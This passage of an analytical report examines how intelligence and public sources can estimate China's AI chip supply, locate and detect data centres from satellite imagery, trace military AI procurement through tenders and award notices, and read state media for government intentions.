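But Kessler and the outside analysts may have been counting different things. Blablová and Rahman report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for companies that turned out to be fronts for Huawei. A 910B uses one such die and a 910C uses two, so 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs need 1.9 million dies. Huawei could therefore have built nearly all of these chips from its Taiwanese stock. Kessler's figure of 200,000 could have been about right if it covered only chips with Chinese-made dies, but it was far too low if it covered every Ascend chip that Huawei could finish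 that year.

Kessler gave no source for the figure. It may not have come from secret intelligence, since the Commerce Department can also learn about chip production from companies, licence applications and published research. The department also had an interest in a low number, because lawmakers were asking whether its export controls worked. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that China was "right behind us", but he had the opposite interest, because Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China.

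By October 2026 the main limit on Huawei's output of AI chips was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that these chips need. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI thought a shortage of it was holding back production. Epoch expected the chips Huawei made in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as those Nvidia shipped. An agency with a source inside Huawei should therefore ask about the company's stock of memory before asking about processor dies.

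### Which numbers a secret source could improve

The ranges in Zakaria's table roughly show where more information would help. Legal imports are uncertain by less than 200,000 H100-equivalents, so there is little point in spying to improve that figure. Smuggled and rented chips are each uncertain by more than a million.

These two parts also matter most for policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power as China in 2027 under current conditions. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, combined with ending H200 licences, would raise that to 12 times. An official deciding how much to spend on enforcement would want to know whether these sources provide half of China's computing power, as Rhodium's figures imply, or a fifth.

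Companies that own data centres hold the best records of rented chips, and many of these companies are American or in countries friendly to the United States. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency had begun to map these rentals. The November rule then extended export controls to Chinese developers' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Licence applications could give officials names and quantities without any spying. But the rule also gives customers a reason to hide behind shell companies, and intercepted messages and bank records are well suited to finding out who controls them.

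A few closely held numbers would show how many chips China can produce domestically. SMIC knows how many working Ascend dies it makes, and Huawei knows how many Taiwanese dies and memory chips it has left. A single stolen inventory record could settle the disagreement over the 200,000 figure. Counting data centres is a poor substitute for now, because published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15 (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). Data-centre operators also know what share of their chips is in use, which would replace the 20 per cent guess in Corvino's calculation.

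For smuggling, a secret source could be most useful by revealing the detection rate. Suppose an agent copies a broker's records of 100 shipments, and analysts find that 25 of them belong to cases that were already public. This suggests a detection rate of about 25 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 18 to 34 per cent. Although the 100 shipments would be a tiny part of the trade, they would narrow the total in the rough calculation above from between 260,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents to between about 450,000 and 870,000.

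The method works only if the broker is fairly typical. An agency is more likely to recruit someone whom investigators have already noticed, and that person's shipments are more likely to be in the public record. The estimated detection rate would then be too high and the estimated total too low. Records from several unconnected brokers, or from a large buyer that had used many suppliers, would reduce this error.

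## Locating data centres and looking for hidden ones

An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a country has still doesn't know where they are, who uses them or what for. Knowing the locations helps analysts check the national total, because every working chip has to sit in a building with power and cooling. It also helps them see which companies will soon have much more computing power. Officials who worry about a secret AI project want to know whether anyone could build a large data centre without outsiders noticing.

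### Finding a site

Public analysts usually need a lead before satellite pictures are much use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find possible sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other people's databases. For example, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite pictures of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

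A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch's researchers look for cooling equipment with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. Chinese substations are harder to recognise because they are often indoors.

Local paperwork can supply details that the pictures don't show. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air. The permit application may include blueprints and the number and capacity of the generators. Outside the United States, such documents are often not online.

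### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives away roughly how much power the computers need. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on the number and size of their fans. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

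number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights, and the 1.74 covers the rest of each server and the network.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings surrounded by rows of chillers, and each chiller has 24 fans. Epoch has six estimates of how much power one building can draw, some from its models and some from direct reports. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. At this kind of site, cooling and other overheads add about 40 per cent to the power the computers use, which leaves about 105 megawatts for the computers. Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported 103.

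The Nvidia B200 chips that Epoch thinks are inside draw about 1,200 watts each, so 103 megawatts can run about 49,000 of them. In the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch uses for comparison, a B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. One building therefore holds roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 127,000 that Epoch published. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows the site as it grew:

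| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite picture, Crusoe's announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Regulatory filing, satellite pictures |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Satellite pictures, Oracle's statement |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
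| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation |

Pictures alone would have misled Epoch about buildings 3 and 4, which looked complete on 24 March apart from a shortage of parked cars. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that only 200 megawatts were running, the capacity of two buildings.

The last row is a guess based on the pace of construction. In March, building 8 looked about as far along as building 3 had in September, so Epoch assumed it would also take seven months to start up. But Epoch's own timeline has building 3 starting on 23 May, which makes the wait eight months and would move building 8's start to late November.

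### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch has compared its cooling model with better evidence in a few places. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and a permit implied about 212. Where Epoch had another figure for a site's power, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. These results overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch adjusted it using the same data. Epoch thinks that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

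Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Images are also useful for checking companies' own statements, which can be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permits for 15.

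### Chinese sites

Epoch AI applies the same method in China, where it has fewer documents to work from. Its *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch took water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured smears on the fans as signs that buildings there were running. The smears appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between.

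Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. Huawei's chips are less efficient, and Epoch also assumes that only about 76 per cent of the racks are full. If Huawei had filled the buildings with B200s, the same 170 megawatts could support about 210,000 H100-equivalents, and the campus would look much the same from above. Converting power to chips is therefore the weakest step in the estimate when an analyst has to guess which chips are inside.

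Pictures don't show who uses a site either. Epoch AI estimates that another campus in the region has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, TikTok's owner, only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. DeepSeek's plans for a data centre in Inner Mongolia became public because people familiar with them talked. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026), they said that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to serve customers and had no current plans to use them for training.

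### How much analysts have located

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) reported that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. These counts are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* uses that unit, and Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holding of around 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The unit matters when looking for a hidden site, because one with 100,000 H100-equivalents could hold just 40,000 B200s.

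The 15 per cent figure is also out of date. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its collection covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. In late November the collection had 99 sites, most of them American.

Chips that have not been located are not necessarily being hidden. Epoch concentrates on the biggest sites and says that its collection is missing many data centres below 100 megawatts. It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is, because sellers report revenue and big buyers talk about their purchases.

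Koopmanschap and Barten could not assign 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Of these, 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million. Epoch's Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, and its separate median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would account for a large part of that million.

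### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites need only the kind of cooling that ordinary buildings have:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Other buildings with the same equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large ones |
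| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 100 H100s fits into a shipping container, and millions of other businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

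The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from one test by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are too few to show that the classifier can't detect small sites. A classifier that finds 60 per cent of them would still miss four in a row about once in 40 tries. The test also included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that gap. The strength of the evidence from larger sites, all of which the classifier found, depends on how many were tested. With ten sites, a classifier that finds 70 per cent of such sites would still find all ten about 3 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold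 rests on this single analysis, and that somebody who tried harder might find smaller sites.

Analysts also have to rule out the false alarms that a search produces. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. If analysts searched a million large buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would have 10,000 false leads to check alongside perhaps 1,000 real sites.

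Some large data centres lack the usual signs even though nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious external fans, but Epoch says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, which probably puts it above 10 megawatts. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

The same limit in megawatts also allows different amounts of computing power in different countries. Ten megawatts supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. A hidden site using Huawei chips would therefore need more electricity, and be easier to find, than one with the same computing power using smuggled Nvidia chips.

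### When the owner is hiding the site

Clymer could test the classifier only on known data centres. Their owners had chosen cooling and power equipment for cost and convenience, and had little reason to care how it looked from above. An owner who wants to hide a data centre will accept higher costs to make it look ordinary. A government owner can also keep permits, electricity records and local news reports from outsiders. Concealment can therefore weaken several kinds of evidence at once, so an analyst who finds nothing in any of them has less reason than it seems to conclude that no data centre is there.

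For this reason Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their count of unaccounted-for chips rules out only hidden sites with more than about a million H100-equivalents. They also say researchers have barely studied concealment.

Sites of this size would matter. With chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as in the earlier example, 10,000 H100s could do the 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro in about four weeks. In the same time, 100,000 could reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Yet 100,000 chips are less than 4 per cent of Zakaria's estimate for China, so nobody would notice if they were missing from the national total.

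Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, each of which could be small. Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory, so analysts would still have to search for those that smugglers have already moved.

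### What agents, intercepts and government satellites could add

A human agent can report what images don't show. A technician at Horinger would know which chips are in the racks, and someone in the accounts department would know who pays for them. The most valuable fact about a hidden site is its address, because analysts can then study one building closely instead of searching a million, and may recognise equipment they would otherwise have overlooked. Intercepted messages between a builder and its suppliers could also reveal the address.

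Government satellites probably take sharper pictures than commercial ones, but their capabilities are classified. One of the few public clues came in August 2019, when President Trump tweeted a picture of an Iranian launch site. Outside analysts estimated that it showed details about 10 centimetres across, compared with about 30 centimetres in the best commercial pictures of the time. Pictures that sharp would help analysts count the small fans on air-cooled chillers, which usually requires a resolution finer than 30 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

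Sharper pictures would help less with finding small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about aircraft, which can fly low and photograph a building from the side, but can still photograph only the outside. If a hospital and a data centre have the same kind of chiller, a sharper picture of the chiller won't show which building is which.

Heat might reveal a hidden data centre if the building gives off far more of it than its apparent purpose explains. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* it advertises them as a way to see when a data centre starts running. This is a sales claim about large, known sites, though a government may have better sensors.

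Researchers without security clearances can't determine how much all this adds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence as one of six ways to check whether countries are keeping to an AI agreement. An agency could do this without the other side's cooperation, but the paper calls its effectiveness unclear. The paper ranks satellite pictures lower, as a supplement to the six.

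A treaty could make the agencies' work easier. Scher notes that nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and banned both sides from interfering with that monitoring. No treaty gives governments similar protection when they monitor data centres.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of this took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

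Outsiders disagreed about what the clues meant. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident with a weapon, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States in 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible. In 1994, after the Soviet collapse had allowed outsiders to investigate in the city, Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

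Satellites could photograph the buildings used by the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they couldn't show whether the equipment inside was for growing vaccine bacteria or anthrax. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more of the programme, though specialists still dispute some of his claims.

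A large hidden data centre would be easier to find than a Biopreparat laboratory. With current chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 80 megawatts for the computers alone, and the equipment has to get rid of the resulting heat day and night. Nearly all advanced AI processors come from TSMC, so the chips also leave sales records. A biological weapons plant needed no comparable power supply, and many ordinary industries used similar equipment.

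The advantage disappears for early AI research, which needs few chips. Scher considers such research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

The closest match to Biopreparat is a secret project inside a publicly known data centre, where only the records or an insider could reveal what the chips were doing. Pasechnik defected about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, whereas a training run lasts weeks or months, so an agency that waits for a defector could easily learn of the run only after the model is finished.

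## Tracking research programmes through papers, hiring and purchasing records

Even a research programme that doesn't need a large data centre has to hire people and buy equipment, and its scientists usually want to publish. Analysts gather the resulting records in bulk to work out what an organisation is researching, who is helping it and who the customer is.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
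|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | Methods, results and who works with whom | What the authors held back or have done since |
| Patent application | An invention that somebody wants to own | Whether anyone has built it |
| Job advertisement | Skills that an employer is looking for | Whether anyone took the job |
| Research grant | What a funder is paying scientists to try | Whether it worked |
| Tender (an invitation to bid for a contract) | What a buyer wants | Whether anyone could supply it |
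| Award notice | Who won a contract, often with the price | Whether the product arrived and worked |

### From records to conclusions

Analysts start by collecting records in the original language. An English search for "autonomous driving" will miss most Chinese tenders, and a Chinese search needs more than one term, because some writers use a word closer to "unmanned driving" and others one closer to "automatic driving". Analysts also have to save copies, since the documents may not stay online.

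Analysts then work out which names refer to the same institution or person. Beihang University is also called Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and two papers by "Wei Wang" may well have different authors. An analyst who confuses two Wei Wangs could conclude that a company's engineer also works at a weapons laboratory. Email addresses, employers and regular co-authors help to tell them apart.

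Analysts then sort the records by subject and count them. An institute that published 10 papers on drone swarms last year and 20 this year may be moving into swarms, unless its total output also doubled.

Finally, analysts look for an explanation that fits the records together. Suppose a chatbot company advertises for radar engineers, publishes a paper with a military university and wins a contract to process data for an air force. Each could have a civilian explanation (cars use radar too, for example), but together they make military work likely. The analyst should still check whether all three come from one small project, since that would reveal little about the rest of the company.

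Job advertisements can also show where an industry is concentrated. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used them to identify the provinces of Jiangsu and Guangdong as centres of AI research. But employers leave old advertisements online and advertise jobs they never fill, so counts of advertisements measure hiring plans better than staff numbers.

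### The Chinese military's AI suppliers

CSET's work on Chinese military purchasing goes back to its 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning*. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains the 343 notices behind that report, for contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned arms companies awarded between April and November 2020. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, used more than eight times as many. They wanted to know how far China had succeeded in drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, and selected their notices in four steps:

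1. They searched military award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for a list of Chinese keywords.
2. They checked the project titles against longer lists of words that suggest AI or something else.
3. They asked an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, whether each notice fitted their definition of AI-related.
4. They accepted the answer if the second and third steps agreed, and had a person decide if they didn't.

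This produced 2,857 notices, some of which probably have little to do with AI. The title keywords include general words such as "data", "server" and "experiment", and the definition covers anything that "may involve" AI. If the keywords and the model misclassified a notice in the same way, no person checked it.

The researchers found 1,747 names of contract winners, which fell to 1,560 when they assigned subsidiaries to their parent organisations. They studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts. They relied on what each organisation disclosed about its owners, which can be misleading. For example, iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, counts as independent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek because iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives.

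Of the 338 organisations, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. But their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned companies. Among contracts with a known price, they received roughly 26 per cent of the money and state-owned companies received 63 per cent. China's older arms makers therefore still receive most of the money, even though most suppliers are newer firms.

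The study is most useful for finding overlooked suppliers. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, although an Australian register of Chinese universities' military links rates it "low risk". Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the register, won a contract for a prototype that helps swarms navigate. Two-thirds of the companies without declared state ownership were founded after 2010. A US government adviser who watched only established arms makers might therefore miss many of them. This supports the recommendation in the National Academies' *Leveraging the Global S&T Community* (2022) that American agencies collect more public information on young foreign companies.

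The sample leaves out all classified contracts. The 2,090 notices with prices add up to only $535.5 million, about a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case. Even a public notice may contain very little detail. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm".

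The notices also name no more than three bidders, so an unknown number of losing bids are missing. McFaul and colleagues found that state-owned companies won 63 per cent of the contracts they were known to have bid for, about the same share as other organisations. They took this as a sign of competition, but the missing bids make it weak evidence.

### What a tender proves

Tenders usually describe a project in more detail than award notices do, but they come earlier, when the buyer may not yet have found a supplier. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 tenders from the same two years. In one, the buyer asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. The researchers could not tell which tenders had led to working systems. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably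 experiments, and some will have failed.

Journalists have used the same kinds of record to study how the Chinese military uses commercial models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen military tenders from that year indicated use of DeepSeek models, while only one referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of purchasing documents over six months in which buyers sought tools built on DeepSeek. These records are good evidence that military buyers wanted DeepSeek models, but they don't show that soldiers were using them in operations, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records existed.

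A tender that names DeepSeek also does not prove that the company was helping the military. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a contractor can install one without telling the company. American companies use Chinese models in a similar way. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one.

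Counting tenders can also exaggerate demand, because a buyer may advertise the same project more than once. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a network on which people practise hacking. The unit wanted a system that worked with DeepSeek and was capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a later notice, dated 10 July, for a military cyber range with DeepSeek and the same two capabilities. The military may have wanted two ranges, or it may have readvertised one project because the first attempt failed. An analyst would need the buyer's name and the project number to find out.

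An award notice is stronger evidence than a tender, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can deliver before announcing the winner. Baptista (2026) reported in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Northwestern Polytechnical had bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. The university has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. The purchase shows that it could still obtain restricted chips, but two H200s would need nearly four centuries to do the computation used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro.

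Prices can help analysts check what a contract covers. The university's cybersecurity school also agreed to pay 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s each. If that meant one server running day and night, it works out as:

441,700 yuan / (8 chips × about 5,110 hours) ≈ 10.8 yuan per chip-hour

Another record in Baptista's review lists a similar Nvidia chip, the H800, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate, the contract looks like an ordinary rental of one server, since its total price would have been suspiciously low for ten.

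Patents and papers can show that researchers used a particular chip, but often not when they got it. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that referred to Nvidia's A100 and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The universities may have bought the A100s before Washington restricted them in 2022. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who studied several hundred tenders, told Reuters that military contractors increasingly claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Both findings could be right, because a patent may describe work on chips bought years earlier, while a tender lists what the military wants to buy next.

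### When publications stop

Sometimes the most informative change in the public record is a disappearance. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Physicists abroad were then publishing a great deal about nuclear fission. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) relied heavily on their papers to argue that a chain reaction was possible.

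By 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too.

Flyorov was right, though Soviet intelligence already had its own evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, secret sources reported a huge British and American effort. Flyorov reached the same conclusion from journals alone, but he could not learn from them how far the West had got or how to build a bomb.

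A halt in publication is stronger evidence of a secret project when it would be unlikely without one. In Flyorov's case, papers had stopped appearing in a busy field with an obvious military use, and its scientists had few commercial reasons to stop publishing. Some of them could have moved to other war work, such as radar, so the halt was possible without a bomb project, but much less likely than with one.

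AI companies often have a commercial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI, for example, cited competition as well as safety when it withheld details of GPT-4. To see the difference this makes, suppose that an analyst initially puts the chance of a secret military project at 20 per cent, and that such a project would lead to silence 90 per cent of the time. The other numbers here are also invented:

| Case | Chance of silence without a secret project | Estimate after silence |
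|---|---|---|
| Fission in 1942 | 10% | about 69% |
| An AI company today | 70% | about 24% |

A company that stops publishing its training methods gives an analyst little reason to suspect a military project. Silence from a university group would be more suspicious, since it usually has less commercial reason for secrecy, as would silence from a team on drone swarms alone while it kept publishing on everything else. Even then, the analyst should check whether the lead scientist has moved to a company.

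McFaul and colleagues note that winning public military contracts can lead to private, invitation-only ones. A company that wins several contracts and then disappears from public purchasing records may therefore have moved into secret work, but it may instead have lost its customers or gone bankrupt.

Gaps in the records can also be mistaken for changes in activity. The study by McFaul and colleagues is missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so comparing all of 2023 with all of 2024 could suggest growth of up to 75 per cent. For May to December, which the researchers could compare fairly, notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249. They call this a 16 per cent increase, but it is 20 per cent.

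### Where to send the spies

An intelligence agency can use public records to work out what it still needs to learn. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb, but deliberately left out some important details. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve when separating uranium isotopes, while Soviet spies supplied some of the missing details. An agency can read a Chinese company's technical papers in the same way. If a paper describes a model's design but not its training data, the agency can ask its agents about the data instead of the design.

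Purchasing records can also identify sellers. The notice for Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200 chips identifies the seller as Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a company for which Reuters could not find contact details. The university's records gave little information about where its chips came from or where its rented servers were. An intelligence agency that intercepted the seller's messages could identify its wholesaler, which might have supplied thousands of chips to other customers. Even a purchase this small could therefore lead the agency to a smuggling network large enough to matter for China's total computing power.

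Technical details in a tender can also provide leads. Probasco and colleagues found a tender for software to test encryption methods, including MISTY (probably MISTY1, which Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013). They suggest that the Chinese military may want to decode old messages it has collected. The software could also be defensive, for example to test China's own systems. Japanese officials would be able to check what harm their old messages could do without knowing which explanation was right, but they would need secret intelligence to find out whether China had collected those messages.

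The House committees' investigation of Zhipu, the company now known as Z.ai, shows a limit of purchasing records. IANS reports that the committees found an October 2024 notice requesting that the company's GLM models run on a military office network. Separately, the committees reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have been asking for help with software the military already had, or planning new hacking tools. A participant or an intercepted message could show what the visits were for.

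An agency that chose its targets only from public notices would learn a lot about small experiments but might miss some of the most important work, such as a large classified project at an established arms maker. The military advertises partly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry, and Probasco and colleagues found no tenders for major weapons systems.

It would also struggle to learn which projects had failed, because a buyer has little reason to announce that software didn't work. A second order for the same product could mean that the first one worked or that it needed replacing.

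Performance is just as hard to judge from public claims. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the timing is right, it doesn't show whether the assessments were good. An agency with a source in the military should ask how the system performed in the military's own trials and whether officers kept using it afterwards.

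## Judging what governments intend to do with AI

Purchasing records show what a government has tried to buy, but officials also want to know what it intends to do next. The presidential adviser might ask whether China's leaders are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, and whether they would slow down if it looked dangerous. People use the word "intention" for four different things, and only spies can discover some of them, but not all.

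| What "intention" can mean | Example | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | A published plan to put AI into factories | Anyone who reads it |
| Private belief | A leader thinks AI could escape human control | The leader and perhaps a few confidants |
| Decision taken | An order to reserve 100,000 chips for one laboratory | The officials who have to carry it out |
| Decision not yet taken | Whether to restrict the best models after a serious accident | Nobody |

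Private beliefs and unannounced decisions are secrets that a spy might discover. Decisions that nobody has made yet are mysteries, and so are a leader's beliefs about questions the leader has never considered, because there is nothing yet for a spy to discover.

The four can also conflict. A leader may think advanced AI is dangerous, order faster work on it for fear of a rival, and publish a policy that mentions neither the fear nor the order.

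### How analysts read controlled media

A ruling party that controls the press uses it partly to tell its own officials what to do. It can mislead foreigners in the same articles, but if it does so too often, it will also confuse its officials. Analysts can therefore learn something from these articles without taking them at face value.

The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) analyzed foreign broadcasts for the US government from 1941. Its German section, under the émigré scholar Hans Speier, sorted commentary by how authoritative it was. In China today, a speech by President Xi Jinping or an official account of a Politburo meeting ranks near the top. An unsigned editorial in the Communist Party's main newspaper carries more weight than an academic's opinion article in the same paper, and an interview on a commercial news site carries much less.

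Analysts then compare the wording with earlier texts. FBIS's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo, gives two Chinese examples. In 1971 the foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about an alleged intrusion by an American plane. China had not retaliated after any of the previous 495, so an analyst could safely expect no retaliation. If one warning in 100 had led to retaliation, the chance of 495 in a row without any would have been under 1 per cent. In December 1978 Chinese warnings to Vietnam included threats of a kind FBIS had not recorded since China invaded India in 1962, and Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later.

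Omissions from a government's broadcasts can be as informative as additions. On 6 December 1941, according to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, FBIS reported that Japanese radio had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The report correctly described the mood in Tokyo, but it did not identify a target or a date. It was also the service's first analytic report, so nobody could check how often the service would have raised a similar alarm when no attack followed.

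Finally, analysts work backwards from the text, asking what its publisher wanted to achieve and then what beliefs, plans or events would explain that aim. FBIS's first administrator, Harold Graves, explained this to Congress in 1944 using the example of a boy who has been in a fight. Asked who won, he says his opponent didn't fight fair, so his parents conclude that he lost.

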